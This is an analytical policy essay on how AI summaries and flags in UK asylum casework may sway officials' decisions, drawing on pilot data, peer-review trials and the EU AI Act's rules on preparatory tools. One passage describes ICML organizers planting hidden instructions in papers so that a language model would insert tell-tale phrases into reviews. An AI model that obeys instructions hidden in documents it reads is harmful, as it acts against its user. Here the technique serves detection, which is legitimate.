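An agency can't ethically give real claimants a deliberately biased assistant, so it may want a measure that works from ordinary records. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose one based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A yes-or-no decision with even odds has an entropy of one bit, and a decision that is certain in advance has none. If $Z$ is the decision and $Y$ is everything the AI produced, the person's share of responsibility is

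$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once someone knows the AI's output. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the decision, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose the AI's outputs lean towards a grant in half of all claims and towards refusal in the other half. The official grants 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. She grants half of all claims, so $H(Z)$ is one bit. Within each group there is still a one-in-five chance that she goes against the AI, so

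$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72,$$

and her share is 72%. If she went against the AI only one time in 20, it would be 29%.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a model of weapons that identify targets but leave the final choice to a person. They conclude that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, so policies that simply keep a human in the loop can be misleading. They also distinguish causal responsibility from the duties that come with a role: an asylum official, for example, can be fully answerable for a decision she contributed very little to.

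One serious problem with using the measure for the asylum tools is that it treats all agreement as the AI's contribution. Suppose the official never opens the AI's output, but she and the AI are each right about 90% of claims and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of claims, and the measure will put her share at only 68%, even though the AI had no influence on her.

The measure can also miss a bias that is the same in every case. If every summary has the same suspicious tone, the tone can't explain why the official grants some claims and refuses others, so it doesn't lower the official's share. Comparing assistants only partly solves this. In the threshold model, officials grant 65.5% of claims with an assistant that favors claimants and 34.5% with one that disfavors them. If each assistant handles half the claims and $Y$ records only which assistant the official used,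 the official's share is still 93%, even though switching assistants changes the decision on 31 of every 100 claims. The number of changed decisions is much closer to what a claimant would care about.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), address the problem of innocent agreement by recording what people think before they see the AI's advice. Their Influence Index is the person's chance-adjusted agreement with the AI after the advice, minus the same figure before it. Suppose an official and the AI each favor granting half of 100 claims, so that they would agree on 50 by chance. If her view matches the AI's in 60 claims before the advice and 75 after it, her adjusted agreement rises from $(60-50)/50 = 0.2$ to $(75-50)/50 = 0.5$, and the index is 0.3.

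Campagner and colleagues calculated the index for four experiments in which clinicians made diagnoses before and after seeing advice from a real or simulated AI. After seeing the advice, orthopedists reading spinal X-rays agreed with the AI 72% of the time, and radiologists reading knee MRI scans agreed 71% of the time. But the index was 0.27 for the X-rays and about zero for the MRI scans, because the radiologists had mostly kept their original opinions. The exact figure for X-rays is unreliable, since only seven orthopedists took part and they read just 12 images, but the contrast illustrates how little we can learn about influence from a simple agreement rate.

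The asylum AI gives no verdict for the official to agree with. As a substitute, an agency could show the AI's summary, flags and questions to other caseworkers who haven't seen the file and ask which decision the material suggests. The official would record her own view after reading the transcript, after seeing the summary and flags, and after the second interview. Any change after the interview would be hard to interpret because it would reflect both the woman's answers and the AI's choice of questions.

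An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Nielsen and colleagues describe a trial in Polk County, Iowa, in which a risk score shifted judges' pretrial decisions both towards release without bail money and towards high bail. An agency could count changes in both directions by giving copies of old asylum files to pairs of officials. The two officials would use the same assistant in some pairs and different assistants in others. If pairs with the same assistant disagreed on 20% of files and pairs with different assistants disagreed on 30%, the extra 10 percentage points would be due to the choice of assistant.

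## Evidence from asylum casework and peer review

Home Office officials began using AI summaries on real asylum claims in 2024, under deadlines and legal duties that volunteers in an experiment don't have. Their experience is the most direct evidence available on the asylum example, but the one published evaluation covers only small pilots. Two scientific conferences have run much larger randomized trials on peer reviewers, who also write reasoned judgments about long documents.

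### The Home Office's two tools

The first tool summarizes the transcript of an asylum interview. The second is a chat-style search tool for country policy. An official handling the woman's claim could ask it how police in her country treat demonstrators, and it would find and summarize the relevant Home Office country reports. Officials must still open the full reports.

Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the Open Rights Group. All asylum officials have had the search tool since July 2025, and the summarizer went live on 27 April 2026, as Norris told Parliament. An official can now read both the claimant's account and the country evidence in the same model's words.

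Neither tool flags inconsistencies or drafts questions. However, *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspectorate's report on June to December 2025, says that some officials had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. More than 80% of surveyed officials liked using semi-scripted interview guides, which contain no AI but resemble a list of drafted questions. The inspectors thought the guides could keep officials from listening to applicants, and they saw signs of this in the case files they examined.

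In October 2026 the Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate was considering an investigation and that the Home Office had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

### What the pilots found

The Home Office ran its pilots between May and December 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Each pilot compared officials who had a tool with officials who didn't.

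| | Summarizer | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analyzed | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

Officials who used the summarizer spent 23 minutes, or 32%, less reviewing each transcript. This implies that they took about 49 minutes per transcript and the comparison group about 72.

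Technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Among users who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Six out of 26 people (23%) were not fully confident in the summary.

Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions using Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. They judged a similar proportion of decisions sound in both groups and attributed none of the faulty ones to the summarizer. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups. None of the 11 interviewees felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, and they thought the summaries couldn't have, because the tool doesn't replace any stage of the process. The Home Office concluded that the tool had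 not affected decision quality, and reached a similar conclusion about policy search.

### Could the pilot have detected an influence?

The interviewees' reasoning is weak because a summary can change how an official understands a case without replacing any stage of the work. Most survey respondents said the summary had helped them understand the case. If the summary gave them their first impression, it probably had some influence on what they did next.

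Even an official with perfect insight into her own mind could not have known whether a different summary would have changed her decision. The earlier experiments give further reason for doubt, since shoppers often underrated the influence of the AI summary that had moved them most. Officials also had an incentive not to say that the summary had swayed them, because that would have been close to admitting that they hadn't weighed the evidence properly.

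Eleven interviews is a small sample. If the interviewees were chosen at random and 24% of all users would have reported an influence, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 11 did.

The comparison of outcomes doesn't rely on anyone's self-knowledge, but it was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. With 334 and 95 cases, the smallest difference in grant rates it could reliably detect was about 16 percentage points, by the sample-size formula used for the eight-arm test. All three subtasks together changed 15.5% of decisions in the threshold model, so the pilot could easily have missed even an effect of that size. Each group also contained only a few dozen officials, some stricter than others, which raises the true detection limit somewhat. For a nationality that made up a quarter of the cases, the limit would be about 32 points.

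The quality check, Calibre, is meant to identify badly made decisions. If slanted summaries turned close cases from grants into well-argued refusals, the share of decisions that passed the check would not change.

The inspectors also found Calibre's data hard to rely on. They could not reconcile their own calculation that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory with the Home Office's figure of 62% for the same period. Senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' assessments of decisions and rated only 38% of them satisfactory. Specialists in the same role had screened the pilot's summaries.

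That screening also limits what we can learn from the pilot about the live tool, because officials in the pilot never saw the worst 9% of summaries. They had little chance to develop habits, since they logged only about three cases each per eight-week phase. Overreliance could grow as people stop double-checking a tool that is usually right, or shrink as they learn its weaknesses.

So the pilot provides reasonable evidence that a screened summarizer did not cause a disaster, but almost none about whether the summaries changed one decision in 20.

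### What reading did the saved minutes replace?

Illingworth argues that the time saving contradicts the claim that officials still read everything. Officials previously spent the 23 minutes saved on the transcript, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that they read the summary instead.

For a 50-page transcript, the averages would mean a drop from about 86 seconds a page to 59. Officials could have saved that time by skipping 16 pages, or by reading every page faster because they already knew the outline of the story. In the law-student experiment, AI highlighting reduced total time by about 30%, but the students were just as likely to scroll to the end of the document.

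Many officials would also have known the case already from conducting the interview. In the inspectorate's survey, 73% said that they always or often used a model in which the interviewer goes on to decide the claim, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. An official who had heard the woman describe the windowless cell might remember it without finding the page again, but one who inherited the file from a colleague would have no such memory.

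The pilot can't distinguish these explanations, because officials logged their own times and nobody tracked which pages they opened. Software could easily record this. Illingworth's argument would be right if summary users stopped opening the later pages, but much weaker if they spent less time on every page.

The summaries were harder to check than they had to be because they did not include references to where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left these out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. Some users said that this limited the time they saved. It also means that an official who doubts a line about the release dates has to search the transcript for it, a step they can skip by trusting the line.

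### Summaries since the rollout

Specialists no longer check every summary before use. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), they sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second stage, 30 failed, which is 15% of the whole sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, although the specialists may have applied a different standard.

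The Open Rights Group's criticism that the Home Office checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases is weaker than it sounds. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, they could estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, whether the Home Office had produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000.

The definition of failure is a bigger concern. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as explaining that a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A serious omission might still make a summary useless for orientation. But a summary that correctly gave the woman's two release dates and left out her explanation would be factually consistent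 and fairly useful, so it would probably pass.

Officials rarely report problems. Illingworth says that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. Even if officials had received only 10,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean about 1,500 bad ones. Perhaps officials noticed many of these and corrected for them without reporting them. Even so, the low number gives little reason to assume that officials would report it if the tool began to slant its summaries.

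The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The inspectors had called the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied".

### The dispute over the duty to read everything

British officials must take all material facts into account when they decide an asylum claim. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, the Open Rights Group's legal opinion from March 2026, argues that the AI tools officials use put this at risk because they write new text instead of only indexing the original. The tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that the official has to weigh. If an official relies on a summary at the expense of the transcript and the summary leaves out something relevant, the decision may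 be unlawful.

The opinion accepts that helping officials to consider all the material facts as efficiently as possible would almost certainly be a legitimate aim. But it says that the Home Office should then have tested how often the tools reported those facts correctly and how often they missed them, instead of relying on the general quality of decisions. It also argues that fairness requires telling claimants about the AI and showing them the summaries.

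Ministers responded to some of these points in Parliament. On 20 April 2026, Norris defended the evaluation by saying that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed its methods. He cited the pilot's figures for error rates. Eight days later he said that the summarizer cannot decide a claim, that officials must read all the evidence first, and that routine quality checks cover whether officials considered every document submitted in support of a claim.

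His answer addresses one of the opinion's complaints, the apparent lack of clear guidance telling officials to consider all the original material. It doesn't settle whether the summaries influence decisions, since a tool can influence a decision without deciding the claim itself. A quality reviewer can check that the decision letter mentions the transcript, but not how carefully the official read it.

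Alsherif and Deen (2026) say in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials don't have to check the AI's output against the original. An official could therefore follow the rule that Norris describes and read all 50 pages without noticing that the summary had left something out.

Working conditions make officials less likely to read material in full. In the inspectorate's survey of 252 officials, 84% said senior managers prioritized the quantity of their work over its quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Officials typically left the job after about 11 months, so many of those using the tools are fairly new to it.

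The same conditions are also the best argument for the summarizer. The inspectors found that officials often explored material facts inadequately and assessed them poorly, when only six of the 252 surveyed officials had used the summarizer. A tired official with no summary might also miss the windowless cell. The opinion compares the tool with an official who carefully considers everything, and by that standard almost any omission is a loss. A decent summary could improve on the work the inspectors observed, even if its slant decided some claims.

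### AI feedback to peer reviewers

Peer review gives a better idea of what a large deployment can reveal. Reviewers for a scientific conference read a paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. The organizers then decide whether to accept it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an AI assistant at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference with about 11,600 submissions.

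The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for AI feedback. The assistant commented on a selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might already answer their questions, and objected to unprofessional remarks. The assistant did not see the reviewers' scores, and its designers told it not to suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore its comments.

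Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because most of the selected reviews that got no feedback were already well written. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they would have revised about 22% of all the selected reviews, still more than twice the control group's rate. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which version was revised, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. All the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

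Scores and acceptance rates differed little between the groups. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

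The trial had about 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points for the effect of the feedback on acceptance. This rules out a 16-point effect like the one the Home Office pilot could have detected, but not a small effect. If the observed 1.5-point difference were real, the feedback would have changed the outcome for at least 115 papers.

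This is good evidence that AI can rewrite part of the reasoning behind many judgments without much effect on the judgments. But the order of work probably limited the effect, because reviewers had read the paper, written their criticisms and chosen their scores before they saw any AI output. In asylum casework, the equivalent would be a tool that checks the official's draft refusal and flags that page 40 might explain the two dates. An agency worried about AI steering its decisions could reasonably prefer such a tool to one that summarizes the transcript before the official has opened it.

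### When reviewers can use AI to understand the paper

A newer trial is closer to the summarizer case. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, which had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or to suggest questions for the authors. The conference thus treated drafting questions as part of the judgment.

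Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the researchers randomly moved 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of those and 26.5% of the papers that stayed under the permissive rule. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. In 940 papers reviewed by randomly assigned reviewers of both kinds, the average difference in scores was 0.002 points, with a confidence interval of about 0.07 either way.

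This is more reassuring the more the rules changed what reviewers did. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive rule. If those answers are representative, the rules changed behavior a great deal, and the average effect of using a model was at most about 0.1 points.

A text classifier suggests a smaller difference in AI use between the two rules. It labeled 48% of the reviews from randomly assigned reviewers under the ban as human-written, and 35% of those under the permissive rule. If the rules changed AI use by only 13 percentage points, the data would be compatible with an effect of about half a point on the six-point scale, which could decide many borderline papers. The classifier can't detect reviewers who used AI only to understand a paper, so the true difference is probably between the two estimates.

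Reviewers also chose their own models and wrote their own prompts, so slants in different directions could have canceled out in the averages. Slants are much less likely to cancel out with the Home Office's single summarizer.

The ICML survey also shows where self-report is useful. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organizers hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model include certain phrases in its output. This caught about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who anonymously admitted to using AI. People can report what they know they did, and may be more honest when they have nothing to fear, but they can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

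### What observation of live systems can establish

An agency such as the Home Office could monitor a deployed system, without running an experiment, to learn how many officials use it, how often its summaries leave out important facts, and which pages officials open. This information is useful, but it doesn't show how officials would have decided the same claims with another assistant.

Comparisons over time are weak evidence of the summarizer's effect. The Open Rights Group calculated that monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. The summarizer is supposed to save time, but these figures don't show that it slowed anyone down, because the Home Office had also reorganized its asylum work, was losing many officials and had a smaller backlog. A change in the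 grant rate would be just as hard to interpret.

The Home Office could have avoided much of this difficulty by introducing the summarizer in randomly chosen units first. Every unit now has it, so none is left for comparison. But the Home Office could still randomly assign new claims to one of two summarizers that had both passed its accuracy checks. Neither would be deliberately biased, which removes the main ethical objection to testing assistants on real claimants.

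Illingworth puts the Home Office's caseload at about 17,500 cases a month, so collecting the 3,140 decisions needed to detect a five-percentage-point difference in grant rates looks feasible, even if only a fraction of cases reach a decision. If the rates differed by more than chance could explain, specialists could compare both sets of summaries with the transcripts to see what each set left out.

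## How rules treat AI systems split into minor tasks

The European Union's AI Act requires a supplier to classify a system by its intended job before selling it. Regulators can't wait for an experiment with thousands of decisions before telling a supplier which rules apply to its summarizer. The act doesn't bind the Home Office, because Britain is outside the EU, but it covers member states that use similar tools on asylum claims.

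### The exemption for minor tasks

The act lists eight areas, including asylum and the courts, where certain uses of AI count as high-risk. These uses remain legal, but suppliers and users have extra duties, such as assessing risks and arranging human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs one of four kinds of minor task. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

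- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates.
- Improving the result of something a person has already finished, such as polishing a text.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- Preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

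Such tasks are exempt because they typically don't "materially influence" the outcome. According to the act's preamble, a system without material influence doesn't affect the substance of a decision, and therefore doesn't affect its outcome. A supplier has to meet only one of the four conditions and doesn't have to show separately that the system is low-risk. But a system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or behavior, is always high-risk.

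Material influence differs from decisive influence. The Commission judges whether a task is merely preparatory by its role in the process and how close it is to the final decision, not by how many outcomes it changes. A credibility score would therefore count as material even if every official ignored it, while a summarizer that changed one decision in 20 could still count as preparatory.

The classification also matters to claimants. Under Article 26 of the act, an agency must tell people when it uses one of the listed high-risk systems to help decide about them. If the system is exempt, this duty does not apply, and the woman may never learn that an AI summarized her interview.

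The high-risk rules for asylum and the courts don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Suppliers and users of older systems in public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to the European Commission.

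The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from them.

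### Counting the parts together

The Commission foresaw that a supplier might split a high-risk system into parts that each look minor. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The Commission calls these arrangements "split architectures". A part that would be exempt by itself is then no longer exempt. The same rule covers AI agents that pass work to each other.

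In one European Commission example, an AI module used for border checks calculates how often travelers on each route overstay, without identifying anybody. A second program, which contains no AI, applies those rates to named travelers and picks some of them for further checks. Neither program is high-risk alone, but the two together are, because they assess the risk that a particular person poses.

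Another example is a tool for judges who handle many similar claims. It extracts the facts of each claim and groups similar cases, searches earlier decisions for comparable cases and patterns of reasoning, and then suggests passages for the judgment. A tool that only extracted facts and grouped cases could be exempt as preparatory, but the complete tool is high-risk, and its supplier can't claim the exemption for those steps separately.

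Both combinations end in an output that openly evaluates the case, either by flagging a traveler as a risk or by proposing part of a judgment. The asylum problem is harder because every output can stay minor while the total effect is large. The term "joint outputs" in paragraph 75 is broad enough to cover this, but the examples do little to help an authority recognize it.

Paragraph 76 also limits the rule by letting procedural or preparatory functions keep their exemption if they are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence a case. Paragraph 108 distinguishes general input from an evaluation of the case. A tool that finds the relevant law and internal guidance for a benefits official can be exempt because it doesn't analyze the claim, but a tool that makes a specific recommendation about the claim can't.

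A summary of one woman's interview is harder to classify than either of these. It is about her case, unlike a list of legal provisions, but it doesn't openly evaluate anything.

### The woman's file under the draft

The European Commission starts from the position that a system is high-risk if it helps an authority examine whether someone qualifies for asylum. This includes early steps, such as analyzing an interview. It then exempts some simple tools. Applied to the woman's file, the draft gives roughly these results:

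| Tool | Classification |
|---|---|
| Summarizes the interview neutrally, without advice | Exempt as preparatory |
| Summarizes it and assesses her credibility, or links her account to the legal tests | High-risk |
| Marks verbatim differences between her two statements | Exempt as procedural |
| Labels the two release dates a credibility concern | High-risk |
| Drafts questions about the two dates | Most likely high-risk |
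| Does all of this in one assistant | High-risk |

The exemption for verbatim differences covers less than it seems to. Comparing text word for word works well on two versions of one document, but the woman's written statement and her interview transcript use different words throughout, so nearly every line would be marked. A useful tool has to recognize that two differently worded passages describe the same release, and ignore differences that don't matter. That means identifying substantive discrepancies, which the Commission lists as a high-risk use. Most inconsistency flags that an official would want are therefore likely to be high-risk.

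The draft has no separate entry for interview questions. However, the tool that marks differences is exempt only if it doesn't recommend follow-up questions, and a system that uses the substance of a live case to recommend next steps is high-risk under paragraph 399. This strictness is sensible because a missing question can matter a lot. A fixed questionnaire that the AI didn't adapt to the claim would probably count as general input, even though it could leave out prison conditions in every interview.

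Under paragraph 400, an integrated assistant is high-risk as a whole if it can influence the substance of the examination, for instance by prioritizing issues or challenging evidence. The neutral summary inside it then loses its exemption, and a supplier can't use the summary to keep the credibility flags from being classified as high-risk.

The European Commission exempts one court tool that suggests factual questions. After a judge drafts her decision, the AI compares the draft with the case file and lists factual points that the draft doesn't seem to address. It isn't allowed to assess credibility or suggest answers. The tool counts as improving a completed human activity because the judge has already finished her draft.

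This distinction fits the evidence from peer review, where AI comments that came after the scoring had little effect on scores. But the Commission also says in the draft that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or legal position. Suppose the tool points the judge to page 40, where the woman explains the two dates, and the judge then decides in her favor. The check is most useful in cases like this, but here it changes the woman's legal position. The Commission could resolve this conflict by distinguishing a changed outcome that the judge reaches herself from one that the tool proposes.

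The timing doesn't remove all influence either. A tool that listed every overlooked point against claimants but only half of those in their favor would still bias the judge's second look against them.

### Three suppliers, three tools

An asylum agency might buy its summarizer, comparison tool and question-drafting tool from three different companies. The question-drafting tool is probably high-risk by itself. The other two may be exempt, because paragraph 400 lets suppliers assess functions separately if they are truly separable and enter service independently.

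The official still uses both tools on the same claim. She reads in the summary that the woman gave two release dates, then sees the dates marked in the documents. In the threshold model, two tools that each lower her log-odds by 0.2 together flip her decision on about 10.5% of claims, twice as many as either flips alone. Their influences add up in her judgment even if the programs are "separable" and exchange no data.

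Paragraph 75 concerns systems that form part of a more complex AI system, which hardly describes two unconnected programs. A strict authority could still try to apply it, because the two tools' outputs jointly influence one decision. The draft gives a clear answer when one supplier splits up its own product, but a much less clear one when a customer assembles the parts.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. Each supplier may not know what else the agency has bought, while the agency knows but didn't make either tool. Under Article 25 of the act, as the European Commission describes it, a user can take on a supplier's duties by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The agency has probably done this if its programmers feed the marked differences into the summarizer and have it open with the most serious one, but probably not if the official just keeps the two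 tools open in separate windows.

The Commission could close much of this gap by asking agencies to list all the AI tools they use on the same decision and assess them together. This would add work, particularly for small authorities that buy ordinary office software, but only the agency can see how all the tools combine.

### What the supplier intends

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its supplier describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission tries to stop suppliers from using disclaimers to avoid a high-risk classification. If a company's terms exclude use in asylum decisions but its advertising promotes that use, the exclusion doesn't count. A general-purpose system is also high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

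This last rule could matter a lot for chatbots, which some British asylum officials have already misused in their casework. If a supplier clearly and consistently excludes such uses, its chatbot isn't high-risk merely because an official ignores the exclusion. The supplier has complied, but the chatbot's influence on the claimant is the same.

The supplier decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It has to keep a written assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants the assessment to describe:

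- what the system is for;
- why it would normally be high-risk;
- which of the four conditions it meets and why;
- why it doesn't profile people.

A supplier can answer all of these questions without measuring whether the system changes anyone's decisions. It also answers them before the system is in use, when nobody knows how tired officials with heavy caseloads will use it. Authorities can later review the classification, demand corrections and fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But they would need a reason to look, and people rarely complain about influence they haven't noticed.

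There is still a good case for relying on a system's purpose. A supplier needs to know its duties before it sells the system, but the size of the system's effect depends on the customer. The same summary could sway a new caseworker with 50 unread pages and hardly affect one who conducted the interview yesterday. Few small suppliers could arrange a trial large enough to measure the effect.

Purpose is a reasonable first guide to which systems need the closest attention. The weakness is that, under the act, an exemption removes all the duties of the high-risk chapter, including those that might have revealed that the system was wrongly classified.

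Classifying a system as high-risk wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Article 14 of the act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. But warnings often did little in the experiments, so an agency would probably also have to make officials record their own views before seeing the AI's output.

### When a neutral summary isn't neutral

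The exemption for summaries depends heavily on the word "neutral", which the European Commission explains mainly by what a summary must not do: advise on next steps, suggest an outcome, assess credibility, add anything the applicant didn't state, or connect her account to the law.

A summary can obey all of these rules and still be slanted by what it omits. For example, it could report the two release dates without adding anything, but leave out that the woman lost count of the days in a windowless cell. In the experiments on summaries, the models often changed the tone without being asked to.

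In other examples, the Commission is stricter about leaving things out. A filing tool for asylum cases is exempt only if it doesn't rank documents by importance or omit any of them. A system that prioritizes issues is high-risk. Yet every summary prioritizes some facts, because it must leave others out to be shorter than the original. The draft's section on lie detectors mentions "non-prioritised summaries" but doesn't explain how a model could write one.

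Under the section on courts, transcribing a hearing is not high-risk, but that could change if an AI then summarizes the transcript or selects the key arguments. So a judge's summarizer might need closer scrutiny than an asylum official's, even though the official also relies on a long transcript to make a serious decision.

The exemption can be read leniently or strictly. Under the lenient reading, a summarizer is neutral if its supplier intends it to be and it makes no explicit evaluations. Under the strict reading, a persistently slanted summarizer does not qualify, because the Commission also says that suppliers must read the four conditions narrowly and in light of the rule against material influence. The strict reading fits the act's purpose better, but it is of little use to an authority that cannot measure slant.

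Measuring slant is much easier than measuring its effect on decisions. Specialists could take old asylum files, list five facts in each that help the claimant and five that hurt her, and check how often the AI summaries keep each kind. If the summaries keep about 85% of the facts overall, detecting a gap of five percentage points takes about 800 facts of each kind, or 160 files. They would need somewhat more files if omissions within a file tend to go together. The specialists would also have to agree on which facts matter, and equal rates wouldn't prove that the summaries are perfectly neutral, since one omitted fact can matter more than four others. But this would test the claim the exemption rests on, at a small fraction of the cost of a trial with officials.

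### When a score becomes the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach to preparatory work in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

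The case was about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, this article protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under SCHUFA's argument, the rule would not have covered its work, because the lender took the final step. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases.

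The Court was worried that dividing the job between two organizations would leave a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This reasoning covers cases where separate organizations do separate parts of a judgment, which the Commission's draft handles least well. It also depends on how the recipient uses the output, whereas the AI Act depends on how the supplier intends it to be used. If asylum officials almost always refused claimants with a low AI credibility score, a court could plausibly treat the score as the decision, however the supplier had described it.

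The ruling would be much harder to extend to a summary, a flag and a question. A court can compare low credit scores with refusals because a score comes close to stating a conclusion, but a summary contains no verdict to compare with the final decision.

Another obstacle is that nobody would normally say the official in the threshold model "draws strongly" on any one of the three subtasks, although together they turn the grant into a refusal. A court could assess the three outputs jointly, as the Commission does with split architectures, but the ruling concerned a single score. The official also questions the woman and is supposed to read the whole transcript, so the agency would argue that no part of the decision was solely automated.

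### What judges in Canada may ask AI to summarize

Quebec's courts addressed selection more directly. On 31 August 2026, four levels of court signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which permits a "strictly descriptive" AI summary of testimony or a document. The summary must not contain any assessment, interpretation, conclusion or "normative selection".

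The courts distinguish descriptive from normative selection. Descriptive selection means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, which only the judge may do.

This comes closer to addressing the problem of the windowless cell than a ban on adding opinions does. Taken literally, though, it rules out most summaries, because it's hard to reduce 50 pages to one without deciding what is relevant. An AI could still produce something like a detailed index that lists each topic in order with a page number. The judge would learn from the entry "conditions in the cell, page 40" that the passage exists, but would decide for herself what to make of it.

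A judge can also comply by selecting the material herself first. The courts take this approach to chronologies, which an AI may prepare from facts the judge has already identified. A judge could likewise choose the passages she considers important and ask for a summary of those. This would save her less time, since she would have to read the transcript first.

An AI may locate information in a specified document, so it could find every mention of the woman's release. But the courts advise against using AI to assess credibility or consistency, or to steer the judge's reasoning. That advice would exclude most inconsistency flags and probably drafted questions.

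Quebec judges must not use AI if the use has "the effect or purpose" of interpreting the relevance of facts, among other things, according to the translation in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). Because the rule covers effect as well as purpose, it applies in principle to a summary that was meant to be neutral but wasn't. But each judge has to recognize the effect in her own thinking, and people are poor at that.

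The Cour supérieure du Québec and the other courts offer a better safeguard in a checklist at the end of the document. The judge checks whether she formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of that work, and avoided using the AI's text as a starting point for her reasons. If not, she should refrain. This is close to the remedy that reduced agreement with AI among veterinary radiologists, but the checklist is optional and has no normative force. *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the Cour supérieure du Québec's press release announcing the guidelines, makes clear that the guidelines as a whole are only recommendations.

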